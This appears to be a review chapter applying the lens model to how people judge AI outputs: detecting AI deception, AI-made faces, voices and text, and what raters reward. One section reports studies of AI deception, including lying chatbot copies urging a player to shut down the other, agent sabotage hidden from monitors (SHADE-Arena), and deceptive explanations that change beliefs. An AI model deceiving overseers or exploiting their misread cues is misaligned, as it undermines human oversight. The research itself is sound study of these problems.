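Bond and DePaulo think people hold back from calling a statement a lie partly because it implies that the speaker is a liar, a serious accusation. People may be less reluctant to accuse a chatbot, but they do seem to resist accusations that come from one. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), participants used a model's predictions to help them judge whether statements were deceptive. Performance was measured by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen lie looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen truth, so .50 is guessing. The better of two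 models scored .90 alone, but people using its predictions reached only .76, so they did not make full use of a cue far stronger than any in the table above. With a poor model, which scored .54, they reached .57.

### Judging whether an AI is lying

Psychologists have proposed that lying might show because liars feel guilt or fear, are physically aroused, or have to think harder. Many of the signs they looked for need a body. Written text has no pitch, pupils, gaze or restless hands, and no trembling voice to make its author seem nervous. If an AI writes that it is nervous, that is another claim to check. Giving the AI a synthetic voice doesn't necessarily bring back the vocal signs, since software sets the pitch.

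An overseer may lose little accuracy by not seeing or hearing the speaker. In the experiments Bond and DePaulo reviewed, judges who read transcripts did about as well as those who heard the speaker, with or without video. Judges who had only silent video were 50.5% accurate.

Text still shows detail, plausibility, logical structure, contradictions, hedging and evasion, but the validity of these cues has to be measured separately for AI. A person who invents a story tends to give fewer details than one who remembers it, which explains the −.20 in the table. A language model can produce invented details as easily as real ones, so we have no reason to expect the same figure.

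*RogueAI* (Candussio, Ballarin and colleagues, 2026) measured some of these cues at an Italian science festival. Each player questioned two copies of GPT-4.1 about an invented incident, such as an offensive email sent from the festival's account. One copy was told to answer truthfully, and the other was allowed to lie. Both were told to persuade the player to shut down the other copy. The player could ask each copy up to four questions before choosing which one to shut down.

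Players picked the deceptive copy in 235 of 415 games (56.6%). They had to choose one of the two, so a general presumption of honesty cannot explain the poor result. Asking more questions did not clearly help. Players put the same question to both copies in about two-thirds of games, but that did not clearly help either. Players who made a direct accusation were right 50.6% of the time, compared with 60.2% for the rest.

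The deceptive copy nevertheless left signs. It hedged in 30% of its answers, compared with 17% for the truthful copy, and asked the player a question about three times as often. Its answers were also slightly shorter. A regression on these markers and the use of ellipses identified the deceptive copy in 75.6% of the games not used to fit the regression. Choosing the copy that used fewer words would have been right 60.8% of the time.

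When two options are equally likely, doubling a hit rate and subtracting one roughly converts it into a correlation. This gives the players an achievement of about .13 and the regression one of about .51. The cues were thus stronger than those in most studies of human lies, and players had much more to gain from using them well. Hartwig and Bond's explanation for human lie detection therefore does not fit this game.

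It is harder to say what the players did wrong. Candussio and colleagues suggest that they ignored style and concentrated on facts and alibis. But the researchers recorded only the questions players asked and did not regress the players' choices on the markers, so there is no estimate of R_s or G. Players may have noticed the hedging and weighed it inconsistently, or relied on some other sign that misled them. People already distrust each other for sounding uncertain, which is close to hedging, so the players' ordinary habits should have helped a little.

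Levine's warning about overfitting also applies here. The researchers fitted the regression to hundreds of games with one model, one set of instructions and three stories, then tested it on more of the same. Another model might hedge more when it is honest. A player, by contrast, had one short conversation with each copy and learned the answer only afterwards.

When the evidence is a record of what an AI did, accuracy varies much more. For *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), Xu, Dahmani and colleagues recruited more than 420 people online to answer questions from nine datasets, three of which tested whether they could detect deception. Individual participants were right on 77.8% of the items from Hidden Agenda, 73.3% from Web of Lies and 43.8% from SHADE-Arena, which tests whether monitors notice sabotage by AI agents. GPT-5-mini scored 81.7%, 81.7% and 57.8% on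 the same items.

People did well when the deception resembled everyday fraud or manipulation. In SHADE-Arena, the model was better than people at noticing sabotage hidden among routine operations. Both had the same material, so the records must have contained some signs that people missed. The size of the gap is uncertain because there were only 64 test items. An overseer who cannot follow a technical log may be like someone watching a liar speak a foreign language. The participants were not specialists, and experts might have scored higher.

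People can also be deceived when they are not looking for a lie. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*, asked 1,192 people to rate how true 20 headlines or trivia statements were. After each rating, an AI told them whether the statement was true or false, and they could revise their answer. Half of the AI's feedback was deceptive. About half the participants also saw the AI's explanations, which came from GPT-3, a model far weaker than current ones.

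Deceptive explanations changed people's beliefs more than honest ones did, and they raised belief in false headlines more than a wrong verdict without an explanation did. Scoring well on a test of reflective thinking did not reliably protect people, and trust in the AI made no consistent difference. But participants found an explanation less credible when its conclusion did not follow from its reasons.

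In lens terms, that last result concerns only cue utilisation. The researchers selected the explanations so that honest and deceptive ones contained roughly equal shares of sound and unsound logic, which left logic with almost no validity as a sign of honesty. The two kinds were also alike in length, sentiment, reading level and subjectivity. This isolates the effect of deception, but we cannot infer from the experiment how well an overseer could do with the explanations a model normally produces.

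The experiment's criterion also contained an error, though one bad item would not overturn the result. One of the paper's example trivia statements is that a plane's black box is black. The answer key marks this as true, and the explanation labelled deceptive says that the box is bright orange. Flight recorders are in fact bright orange, so anyone persuaded by that explanation ended up with the right answer.

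The researchers arranged the deception in both the festival game and the headline experiment, so they knew where it was. An AI that misleads people without being told to may leave different signs. It may also state something false without meaning to deceive, and an overseer who looks only for signs of lying could approve the error.

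## AI-made faces, voices and text, where valid signs are misread

People are bad at telling AI-made faces from photographs of real people, as they are at detecting lies, but a lens analysis found a different cause. Lies leave few signs, and people mostly rely on the right ones. The AI-made faces had plenty of visible signs that they were AI-made, but people took some of the strongest as signs that a face was real.

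In *AI Hyperrealism*, Miller, Steward and colleagues (2023) showed each of 124 White American adults 50 photographs of real White people and 50 White faces made by StyleGAN2, an image generator released in 2020. Participants judged whether each face was human or computer-generated, so the criterion was whether the person in the picture existed. They called 65.9% of the AI faces human, compared with 51.1% of the real ones, so they were right 42.6% of the time. Random guessing would have averaged 50%, and reversing every answer would have scored 57.4%.

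Participants' average d′ was −0.49, which a general habit of calling faces human cannot explain. They could partly tell AI-made faces from human ones, but drew the wrong conclusion from what they saw.

Miller and colleagues found the same thing when they reanalysed data from an earlier experiment with 315 people. Participants called 69.5% of White AI faces human, but only 52.2% of real White faces. For faces of other races, the two figures were almost equal, at 50.5% and 51.3%. About 69% of the faces used to train StyleGAN2 were White, which may have made its White faces especially convincing. The new experiments used only White faces, so they could not test that explanation.

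### What made the AI faces look human

To find out what had misled people, Miller and colleagues asked another 610 people to rate the same faces. Each rater scored either the men or the women on one of 14 attributes, such as symmetry, familiarity or how alive the eyes looked. The researchers did not tell the raters that some faces came from an AI, and they excluded 44 people who guessed.

Some of the attributes came from face-space theory, which treats each face as a point whose position depends on how it differs from the average face. Most real faces lie fairly near the centre. An image generator learns the most common patterns in its training data, so the researchers expected its faces to lie even nearer. They therefore predicted that these faces would look more average, familiar and attractive than real faces, and less memorable. The ratings confirmed all four predictions. Most of the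 other attributes came from what the first group said they had looked for.

The researchers then fitted a mediation model, which split the link between a face's true type and the percentage of people who called it human into separate paths through the 14 attributes. The strength of each path is the attribute's cue validity multiplied by its cue utilisation. Cue validity is the attribute's correlation with being a real face. Cue utilisation is measured here by the attribute's weight in people's verdicts, with the true type and the other attributes held constant. The table gives eight of the 14 attributes, with figures from the supplement by Miller and colleagues.

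| Attribute | Correlation with being a real face | Weight in verdicts of "human" | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well proportioned | −.81 | .58 | −.47 |
| Familiar | −.52 | .21 | −.11 |
| Memorable | .64 | −.15 | −.10 |
| Attractive | −.54 | −.28 | .15 |
| Symmetrical | −.68 | −.22 | .15 |
| Consistent lighting | −.56 | −.12 | .07 |
| Image quality | −.60 | −.10 | .06 |
| Distinctive | .68 | .01 | .00 |

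A negative product means that the attribute pushed verdicts away from the truth. Proportions misled people the most. Raters scored the AI faces 71 out of 100 on average for being well proportioned and the real faces 50, but the people judging the faces took good proportions as a sign of a real person. They also tended to judge familiar and forgettable faces as real, although such faces were more often AI-made. Together, these three misread attributes had an effect (β) of −0.67, on the same scale as a correlation.

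People used three other attributes correctly. They were suspicious of attractive faces, symmetrical faces and consistent lighting, all of which were more common among the AI images. Their combined effect was 0.37, too small to cancel the −0.67. Distinctiveness was a strong sign of a real face, but people gave it almost no weight. The weight they gave to image quality was also too small to distinguish from zero.

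The total effect, which is achievement (r_a) measured across the 200 faces, was −0.41. As with lies, pooling many people's verdicts makes the correlation stronger, and for single verdicts it is only about −.15. A direct effect of −0.22 remained after the model accounted for all 14 attributes, so something the researchers did not measure also made AI faces look human. This direct effect is slightly more than half of the total effect, although the researchers write that their attributes explain most of the total.

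They did not report matching (G), but their figures can be used to estimate it roughly. The cue-based part of the lens equation is about −.36, which is the sum of each attribute's validity multiplied by its weight in a regression that leaves out the true type, as the equation requires. That regression has a consistency (R_s) of about .80. Predictability (R_e) must be at least .81, because proportions alone correlate that strongly with the truth. Dividing −.36 by the product of R_s and R_e gives a G near −.5.

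### Why this is the opposite of lie detection

Miller and colleagues also trained a random forest, a machine-learning method that combines many decision trees, on the average ratings. When tested on faces left out of its training, it classified 188 of the 200 correctly (94%). It used only people's ratings, so it could not have relied on pixel patterns that people cannot see. The raters had seen the signs and recorded them accurately, even though they were not looking for AI.

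Hartwig and Bond estimated R_e for lies at only .36. For these faces, perfect matching would raise achievement from −.41 to at least .65 if judges stayed equally consistent. In principle, telling people that good proportions made a face more likely to be synthetic could have helped them recognise StyleGAN2 faces.

The 94% overstates what one viewer could do, because at least 20 people rated each face on each attribute, and their average is much steadier than any one person's impression. Judging by how well the raters agreed, a single person's rating of proportions would correlate with the truth at roughly .6 instead of .81. That is still about three times the correlation between detail and lying.

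The weights need careful interpretation because well-proportioned faces are often symmetrical and attractive too. People's dislike of symmetry appears only when the model holds proportions constant. The researchers did not edit any faces to test whether worse proportions would make people more suspicious. Participants' accounts of their own methods add little, since only 5.6% of the reasons they gave concerned proportions or how the features fitted together, while 10.1% concerned skin or wrinkles and 7.9% the eyes.

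After each verdict, participants rated their confidence from 0 to 100. Those who made more errors on AI faces were more confident about them (r = .39), while those who made more errors on real faces were less confident about them (r = −.24). Miller and colleagues also calculated how well each person's confidence separated their right verdicts from their wrong ones, and 59% of participants were more confident when they were wrong. A likely explanation is that a misleading cue can be clear. Someone who believes that a familiar, well-proportioned face must be real will feel surest about the faces that show those features most strongly. If the same thing happened in oversight, reviewers asked to flag the verdicts they doubted would miss many of their errors.

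### False rules about AI-written text

People also had false rules about AI-written text. Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (2023), in *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed*, ran six experiments in which 4,600 people judged whether a person or an AI had written an online profile. The human profiles came from Airbnb hosts, users of the dating site OkCupid and freelancers on the site Guru. The AI profiles came from GPT-2 and GPT-3, language models that predate ChatGPT and were further trained on profiles from the same sites.

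In the three main experiments, accuracy was between 50% and 52%. Paying a bonus for accuracy did not help, nor did telling people after each profile whether they had been right. But people agreed with each other slightly more often than they would have by guessing at random, so Jakesch and colleagues looked for rules that participants shared.

They measured about 180 features of the profiles, mostly by computer. Software could not reliably judge three of the features, so they asked 1,300 other people to mark profiles that seemed nonsensical, repetitive or ungrammatical. They narrowed the list to 15 features and fitted two regressions, one predicting whether participants thought an AI had written the profile and the other predicting whether an AI had actually written it. This is the design of a lens analysis, although they did not calculate the lens equation.

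Participants interpreted three of the 15 features correctly. They took nonsense and repetition, which were more common in AI profiles, as signs of AI, and conversational words, which were more common in human profiles, as a sign of a human writer. They misread four other features. They took grammatical errors, long words and unusual word pairs as signs of AI, although human writers produced more of all three, and they took contractions as a sign of a human writer, although the AI used more of them. Jakesch and colleagues classed the other eight features as uninformative, including first-person pronouns and words about family, both of which made participants think a person was writing.

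These false rules lowered accuracy, but perhaps not by much. Participants were right 51.7% of the time. A simple rule was right 58.8% of the time by calling a profile AI-written if at least a third of its labellers had found it nonsensical or repetitive. The rule used only two cues, so a better one might have scored higher. But 58.8% is far below the 94% for faces, and the cues to authorship in these short profiles may have been weak as well as misread. A regression on the 15 features correctly predicted only 57.6% of participants' verdicts on new profiles, so participants may also have judged inconsistently or used cues that nobody measured.

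Jakesch and colleagues then tested whether an AI could exploit the rules. They generated many profiles with the same language models, used predictions of people's verdicts to pick those most likely to seem human, and showed a sample to new participants. The participants judged 65.7% of the selected AI profiles to be human, compared with 51.7% of human-written profiles and 51.6% of ordinary AI profiles. Among the selected freelancer profiles, the figure was 71%. One of these begins "I am a mother of three and a grandmother of two", which has little to do with freelance work but fits the rule that people write about their families.

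Choosing among the models' outputs was enough to change people's verdicts, even though the models had not become better writers between the two sets of experiments and the predictions used to choose were right less than 60% of the time. This is stronger evidence than the regressions alone, because the researchers used the predictions to change what people saw and the verdicts changed as expected. It doesn't show which feature caused the change, since the selected profiles could differ from the rest in many ways.

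### Whether the old signs still work

The experiments above are now mainly of historical interest, because the validity of a cue depends on the generator, and generators have changed a great deal since StyleGAN2, GPT-2 and GPT-3.

*From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) compared faces from five generators. These included StyleGAN2 and its successor StyleGAN3, which belong to an older family called generative adversarial networks (GANs), as well as Stable Diffusion 3.5, which turns a written description into an image, and the image generator in GPT-5. Annotators looked for visible faults in 100 images from each generator. Then 524 people each judged faces from one generator mixed with real photographs. The last row of the table gives their accuracy on single images before any training, averaged over the two groups that were later trained differently.

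| Sign | StyleGAN2 | StyleGAN3 | Stable Diffusion 3.5 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odd teeth | 1–20% | 20–50% | none | none |
| Mismatched sides of eyeglasses* | over 50% | over 50% | none | none |
| Mismatched earrings* | over 50% | over 50% | 20–50% | none |
| Hair merging with skin | 20–50% | over 50% | 20–50% | 1–20% |
| Overly smooth skin | none | none | over 50% | 1–20% |
| "Too perfect" overall style | none | none | over 50% | over 50% |
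| People's accuracy | 57% | 65% | 89% | 78% |

*Share of the images that showed the accessory.

People recognised the GPT-5 faces as AI-made more often than the StyleGAN ones, even though someone who had learned to check teeth, glasses and earrings would find nothing wrong with them. Guo and colleagues suggest that people easily notice an overall polish but have to search for a flaw in one earring. That fits the pattern in the table, but they did not regress people's verdicts on the signs, so the explanation is an inference from five generators.

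The percentages also don't measure cue validity, because they leave out how often each sign appears in real photographs, where some people also have signs such as odd earrings.

The row on overall style seems to conflict with the earlier lens analysis. The annotators found no StyleGAN2 images that looked too perfect, yet Miller and colleagues' raters scored StyleGAN2 faces as better proportioned and more attractive than real ones. Both results can be right, because an average over many ratings can show a difference too small for one annotator to label. AI faces may always have been a little too regular, and people may have begun to distrust the regularity only when it became obvious. Repeating the 14 ratings on newer images could test this.

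*Frontier vision–language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) also found that people did well on newer faces. It reanalysed the verdicts of 1,667 adults who had judged real portraits and versions of them made by ChatGPT-4o and Imagen 3, Google's image generator. Participants were right 85% of the time and did not lean towards answering either "real" or "AI-generated". Accuracy fell from 88.5% among people in their twenties to 65.9% among those in their sixties. Participants caught 80.4% of ChatGPT-4o's portraits and 88.9% of Imagen 3's.

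About two-thirds of these participants said they had looked at texture, and a similar share said that some images resembled paintings. After the researchers adjusted for age, sex and device, texture was the only one of the nine visual cues on their checklist associated with higher accuracy. People who reported using it scored 3.8 percentage points higher. The 43% who said they looked at the eyes were less accurate than the rest. These are self-reports, and a link between a reported method and a score does not measure the cue's validity.

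Confidence was a better indicator of accuracy in this study than in Miller and colleagues'. People who were more confident in their ability to spot AI images were more accurate, with a correlation of .38. The two studies measured confidence differently, so the figures are not strictly comparable. Even so, we expect confidence to indicate accuracy better when the most obvious cues point to the right answer.

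These results don't show that people can now recognise AI faces in general. The participants in Kim and colleagues' study were volunteers, many of them young, who had come across the test online. The real photographs in both studies came from Flickr, a photo-sharing site, where ordinary snapshots may look less polished than generated portraits. Someone making a fake profile could ask for a less flattering picture or keep only the most convincing one. The generated portraits are also more than a year old, and image generators may have improved since then.

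### Machines looking at the same portraits

Kim and colleagues gave the same task to 19 vision-language models, which can read both images and text. The 14 tested in June 2026 did no better than adults in their twenties and thirties. Of the five released in July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.8% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 averaged 91.9% over five runs with different sets of labelled examples, compared with 88.5% for people in their twenties.

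The models' answers were less balanced than people's. In its main run, Claude Fable 5 caught all 132 AI portraits but also called 22.7% of the real photographs AI. Its d′ was 3.41, compared with about 2.3 for people in their twenties, but its strong bias towards answering "AI" limited its accuracy in that run to 88.6%. An older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered "AI" for 87% of all images.

The models also gave reasons for their answers, many of which resembled the signs people mention, such as smooth skin and odd lighting. When models mentioned overly smooth skin, their accuracy was 24 points higher than usual on AI portraits and 78 points lower on real photographs, because they called skin too smooth whenever they had decided that the image was AI-made, rightly or wrongly. An overseer would therefore learn less from these explanations than their detail suggests.

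### Video and voices

Average results across many experiments are much worse than 85%. *Human performance in detecting deepfakes*, a meta-analysis of 56 papers with 86,155 participants, covered deepfake images, video, audio and text, meaning AI-made or AI-altered media that looks or sounds authentic. It found that people's overall sensitivity was not significantly above chance. Its searches ended in October 2024, so it does not cover the newer portraits described above. A later meta-analysis limited to faces, *Are humans able to discriminate between real and deepfake faces?* (Stockner, Convertino and colleagues, 2026), found only 62.2% accuracy even in experiments that tried to improve detection.

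An average like this mixes generators whose output is easy to detect with ones whose output is hard to detect. In Guo and colleagues' experiment alone, untrained accuracy ranged from 57% to 89% depending on the generator. Pooled accuracy also can't show whether errors come from weak cues or from people misreading valid ones.

For AI-made voices, an earlier version of the 56-paper analysis, *As good as chance*, put accuracy at 62%. This estimate came from only eight results, and its confidence interval, from 38% to 83%, includes the 50% expected from guessing. *Beyond Seeing Is Believing* (2026) reviews work in which highly realistic synthetic audio was particularly hard to recognise. According to *Fooling the Mind Twice* (2026), listeners cannot reliably identify synthetic speech even when they know that some of what they hear is fake.

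To diagnose these errors, researchers would need to do for voices what Miller and colleagues did for faces. One group would rate recordings on features such as rhythm, breathing and emotion, and another would judge which speakers were real.

There is a little more evidence about cues in video. The studies reviewed in *Fooling the Mind Twice* suggest that viewers overestimate their ability to spot fakes and rely on visual cues that are inconsistent or uninformative. Specialised detection software usually does considerably better than people on the same clips, but this doesn't prove that viewers are missing valid signs, because software can pick up traces that no viewer could see. The random forest in the face study is stronger evidence of missed signs because its only inputs were human impressions.

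*Human-AI Ensembles Improve Deepfake Detection in Low-to-Medium Quality Videos* (Postiglione, Gortner and Subrahmanian, 2026) found that people outperformed the best AI detectors, particularly on clips of low to medium quality. People and detectors also made different mistakes, so combining their verdicts gave better results than either alone. Viewers must therefore be using some valid information that the detectors do not use, although accuracy figures cannot identify it.

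### Readers who have learned the signs of AI text

Experience seems to make a large difference to recognising AI text, though it made almost none to lie detection. For *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) hired nine freelancers to read non-fiction articles and decide whether a person or an AI had written each one. Half the articles came from American newspapers and magazines, and an AI wrote the other half to match them in title and length.

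Four of the readers seldom or never used language models for writing. In the first set of 60 articles, they identified 56.7% of the AI articles but also labelled about 52% of the human ones as AI, a d′ of roughly 0.1. The five who often used language models for writing identified 92.7% of the AI articles and mislabelled only 3.3% of the human ones, a d′ of about 3.3. The inexperienced readers were still confident. They rated their confidence at 4.0 out of 5 on average, compared with 4.4 for the experienced readers.

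The five experienced readers then judged 300 articles, including some that an AI had paraphrased and some from OpenAI's o1-pro, a model they had not seen before. The majority verdict was wrong on one of the 300. For the last 60 articles, Russell and colleagues collected the signs these readers said they used and instructed o1-pro to avoid them, but the majority still judged all 60 correctly.

The readers' explanations suggest why the two groups differed. Inexperienced readers took any fancy word or a neutral tone as a sign of AI, and expected human writers to have better grammar. These rules resemble those Jakesch and colleagues found. Experienced readers looked for particular words that AI models overuse, such as "testament" and "crucial", and knew that human writers make more grammatical mistakes. They also noticed predictable sentence patterns, a lack of surprises and quotations in which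 every expert spoke the same way.

None of the five experienced readers relied on all the valid signs. At least 63% of the articles by GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet included someone called Emily or Sarah, but only one reader mentioned suspicious names. Readers who use different signs tend to make different mistakes, which is probably why the majority verdict was more accurate than most of the individual readers.

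Some experienced readers became less accurate when the model changed. One correctly identified 86.7% of GPT-4o's articles and all of Claude's as AI-generated, but only 16.7% of o1-pro's and none of the articles o1-pro wrote to avoid detection. This reader took contractions and slang as signs of a human writer, and o1-pro used both. Jakesch and colleagues' participants made the same mistake about contractions with much weaker models.

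The study cannot establish that using AI for writing teaches people to recognise it. Russell and colleagues found one reader who did exceptionally well, then recruited four others with similar backgrounds. People who choose this work may already have been unusually attentive readers. We also cannot calculate G for either group, because the evidence about cues comes from the readers' own explanations. The near-perfect majority verdicts do show that the articles contained enough signs for people to recognise. AI judges can find such signs too. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) report in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI* that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon identified 97% of fully AI-written texts.

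### Recognising AI text is not the same as checking it

An overseer usually knows that an AI produced the output and needs to know whether it is correct. One of Russell and colleagues' experienced readers might correctly label 100 chatbot answers as AI-written and still not know which 40 of them were wrong.

The word "crucial" may be a good sign that an AI wrote a passage without being a sign that the passage is wrong. Russell and colleagues did not check whether the articles were accurate, because their readers seldom treated accuracy as an important sign of authorship.

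*Understanding Human Heuristics in Context-Sensitive Image Captioning* (Jiang, Dale and Lu, 2025) compared judgments of authorship with judgments of quality. Students saw pairs of captions for news photographs, one by a journalist and one by GPT-4V, an early OpenAI model that could interpret images. Some students chose the caption they would publish, and others chose the one they thought an AI had written.

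When the AI had seen only the photograph, students identified the AI's caption 71% of the time. When both the AI and the students had the accompanying article, accuracy fell to 51%, and those choosing a caption to publish preferred the AI's 61% of the time. The article helped the AI name the people and places in the picture, which made its captions more informative and removed a useful sign that an AI had written them.

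The students also relied on different cues for the two questions. Their preferences were clearly related to how well a caption matched the picture, as scored by software, but their guesses about which caption was AI-written were only slightly related to it. Those guesses depended more on style, and some of the students' rules about style were wrong. For example, they associated words about the past with AI, although the journalists used more of them.

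So a person with poor intuitions about AI style may still notice whether a caption suits its photograph. This ability is closer to what an overseer needs, but Jiang and colleagues asked only which caption people would choose. A student could prefer the more informative caption without checking whether the person it named was in the photograph.

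## Which features of an AI answer raters reward

Like the caption study, most data on what people prefer in AI answers does not record which answers were right. Two examples are PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023 in which people from dozens of countries talked to AI models, and Community Alignment, a newer one with annotators in five countries. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026) explains that PRISM participants scored each answer from 1 to 100, while Community Alignment participants only picked the best of four, so the order of the other three is unknown.

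Such data covers only the judge's half of the lens. A researcher can use it to estimate cue utilisation and, with enough ratings per person, consistency (R_s), but estimating cue validity, R_e, G and r_a also requires data on the criterion.

Some researchers leave the criterion out on purpose. For *What's In My Human Feedback?* (2026), Movva, Milli and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding problems, from seven preference datasets. They expected correctness to explain most of the ratings on those questions, and their method probably could not have detected its effect. Removing them is reasonable in a study of taste, but the results can't show whether people reward wrong answers.

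### Letting software find the cues

In most lens studies, the researcher decides which cues to code and may miss some that matter. Movva and colleagues instead used software to find the cues. For each pair of answers, they converted both into embeddings, lists of numbers that summarise a text's meaning, and subtracted one from the other. They then trained a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, to describe each difference using about four of 32 possible features. They had a language model name each feature, for example "uses emojis", based on pairs in which it was especially strong. Finally, they used a regression to estimate how much each feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred, holding the difference in word count constant.

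On LMArena, a website where users vote between two models' answers, headings, lists and bold type raised an answer's win rate by 19 percentage points, and refusing the request lowered it by 31. In HH-RLHF, a dataset Anthropic released in 2022, complying with a violent or illegal request lowered the win rate by 14 points. Reddit users liked jokes and informal language, which raters in HH-RLHF and PRISM disliked. In Community Alignment, emphasizing sustainability lowered the win rate by 34 points.

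These features achieved about two-thirds of a trained reward model's improvement over guessing, so the other third of what is predictable about the ratings depends on other things. *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences*, which used the same kind of network on six datasets, found that five to ten concepts accounted for much of the signal. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, 2025) had already compressed preference data into written principles that can reveal annotators' biases.

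Raters can only show a preference for a feature that varies between the answers they see, so a feature can seem unimportant to them because the answers hardly differed in it. PRISM's answers came from 21 models, which differed in style, tone and willingness to discuss a subject. Community Alignment's answers came from one model instructed to express diverse values, so they differed more in content.

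### When the criterion is in dispute

Whether a vote against a refusal is a mistake depends on what the vote is supposed to measure. If the criterion is usefulness to the person asking, a refusal is usually a poor answer. If the criterion includes harm to other people, some of those votes are errors, because Movva and colleagues found that LMArena users often preferred toxic content to a refusal. Changing the criterion leaves raters' utilisation of the refusal cue the same, but may even reverse the sign of the cue's validity.

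If a researcher uses the rater's own preference as the criterion for matters of taste, the rating and the criterion are almost the same thing, so achievement is high by definition. To learn about error, the researcher needs a second judgment to compare with the first, such as what the same person thinks after using the advice for a week.

Experimenters can sometimes reveal an error without settling the right answer. They change something that should not affect the verdict and see whether the verdict changes. In *The Human-Authorship Halo*, Haverals and Martin (2026) did this by changing labels. They asked 556 people which of two passages better matched a given style, such as Cockney or a sonnet. One passage came from an English translation of Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a 1947 book that retells a trivial story about a bus passenger in 99 ways. GPT-4 wrote the other.

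People chose the AI passage 55.3% of the time without labels, 47.8% with correct labels, and 61.5% when the labels were swapped. The passages stayed the same, so the 13.7-point difference between correct and swapped labels came from the labels. In thirteen language models that did the same task, the bias toward the "human" label was larger, at 34.3 points.

Nobody can say which passages matched their styles better, but changing a passage's label doesn't change its style, so some people must have been judging something else. They may have been responding to Queneau's reputation, since the human label named him. Haverals and Martin found the same pattern with neutral labels, but they tested those only on the language models.

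Most overseers know that everything they check comes from an AI. An "AI-generated" label can make them stricter or more lenient, but it can't help them tell good outputs from bad ones because it applies to every output. The label matters more when people compare AI work with human work.

### What 1,396 people rewarded

*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) is the most detailed analysis of the judge's half of the lens. It uses the PRISM dataset and covers 29,347 answers from 21 models, rated by 1,396 people living in 35 countries. Before talking to a model, participants rated how important qualities such as helpfulness, factuality, safety and creativity were in an AI's answers. They then had up to seven conversations. In each, up to four models answered the opening message, and the participant scored every answer. Afterwards, participants rated their favourite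 answer on seven of the qualities and said how much each had mattered to their choice.

The researchers used software to measure 12 features of each answer. Seven stood in for the seven qualities covered by the survey. For example, the number of cautionary phrases stood in for safety. The other five, which the survey had not covered, were length, lists and headings, positive sentiment, phrases that praise or validate the user, and refusal language. The regression compared answers to the same message, which removes differences between raters and between requests. It also controlled for which model wrote the answer and where the answer appeared on the screen.

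Length had the largest weight. An answer one standard deviation longer scored 5.56 points higher, other things being equal. Relevance to the request added 3.69 points, lists and headings 1.93, and coherence 1.58. Refusal language lowered the score by 2.14 points. Cautionary phrases made almost no difference (0.05).

These weights are modest compared with the 52-point gap between the best and worst answers in a typical conversation. The features, the AI model and the screen position together explained 25.6% of the variation in ratings within conversations, compared with 19.5% for the model and position alone. The square root of .256 is about .51, well below the average R_s of .80 in other lens studies. But those studies usually fit separate weights for each judge, while this analysis fit one set for all raters.

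The weights also changed with the request. Length had more weight when the participant had written a long message or chosen a controversial topic, and refusal language lowered ratings less on controversial topics. Later in the conversations, participants rated pairs of answers from a single model, and the weight on length fell to 1.84 points.

Participants tended to see longer answers as more factual and informative, although the association was small (.09). A count of numbers and capitalised words, used as a stand-in for factuality, had almost no relation to how factual people thought an answer was (.01). People may therefore use length as a cue to factuality, but Chen and colleagues had no independent measure of accuracy and could not test whether longer answers were more accurate.

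It may well have been valid for these answers. Their median length was only 57 words, and PRISM capped how long they could be. Someone who prefers 90 words to 50 may want the question answered properly. We can't infer from this that people would prefer 900 words to 500, or that they would be wrong to.

### Whether people know what they reward

In the survey, participants rated the importance of helpfulness at 89.6 out of 100 on average, and factuality at 88.7. Reflecting their own values came last, at 54.2. Chen and colleagues tested whether people who gave a quality higher priority also gave more weight to its stand-in when they rated answers. On average, people who gave a quality one standard deviation more priority gave its stand-in only 0.09 points more weight (confidence interval −0.08 to 0.25).

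Poor self-insight is the obvious explanation, but poor measurement could produce the same result. Earlier lens studies found that the weights people say they use only partly match the weights a regression recovers from their judgments. However, a count of cautionary phrases may have little to do with what people mean by safety, and most of the stand-ins were only weakly related to the qualities they were meant to represent.

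To check this, Chen and colleagues measured each quality by how other participants had perceived the model that wrote the answer. The link to stated priorities then rose to 0.93 points. People who cared about creativity, for example, tended to give higher ratings to models that others found creative. When they deliberately paired each priority with the wrong quality, the link disappeared (−0.06). This is good evidence that people have some insight and that the text measures had missed it.

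Averages of many people's impressions are more reliable than a word count, and that alone could strengthen the link. The averages for different qualities were also very similar, with a mean correlation of .92 across the 21 models, so they may largely measure general quality. When the researchers removed what the qualities had in common, the link fell to 0.29. When they used all 12 text features together to predict people's perceptions, the link was 0.42, which they could not reliably distinguish from the other two. Because weights vary with the request, no single list of priorities could match them exactly.

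People may have more insight into a feature they can name. The survey did not ask about length, but some participants mentioned it in their written feedback. Using coding rules, the researchers found that 7% of participants asked for shorter answers at least once and 24% asked for longer answers at least once. The rules missed roughly four in five such requests, so the true shares are probably higher. People who asked for shorter answers in other conversations gave length less weight, and this held when the researchers counted only earlier conversations. Participants' seven stated priorities, taken relative to each other, did not predict how much weight they gave length.

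The reasons people gave for particular choices were closely related to their impressions of the answer (.55) and hardly at all to its measured length (.03). A person who says they chose an answer because it was informative may be describing their impression accurately without knowing that length helped create it. The link between reasons and impressions may be inflated because participants reported both at the same time, after making their choice.

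This personal information did little to improve predictions of what people would choose. A model that used the same weights for everyone ranked 65.8% of answer pairs correctly. Adding people's written feedback improved this by 0.13 percentage points, the largest gain from any personal information. Stated priorities gave no detectable improvement, and demographic details made the predictions worse. Switching to a more flexible model with no personal information improved accuracy by 1.11 points.

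People differ in what they reward. The weight on length averaged 0.23, measured in standard deviations of a person's ratings, and its standard deviation across people was 0.17. If these weights follow a normal curve, about one person in eleven marks longer answers down. But the median person had only six conversations, too few to identify who does this. On average, weights estimated from half of someone's conversations correlated at only .02 with weights from the other half. Simulations in which people really did differ by the estimated amount gave similarly low correlations.

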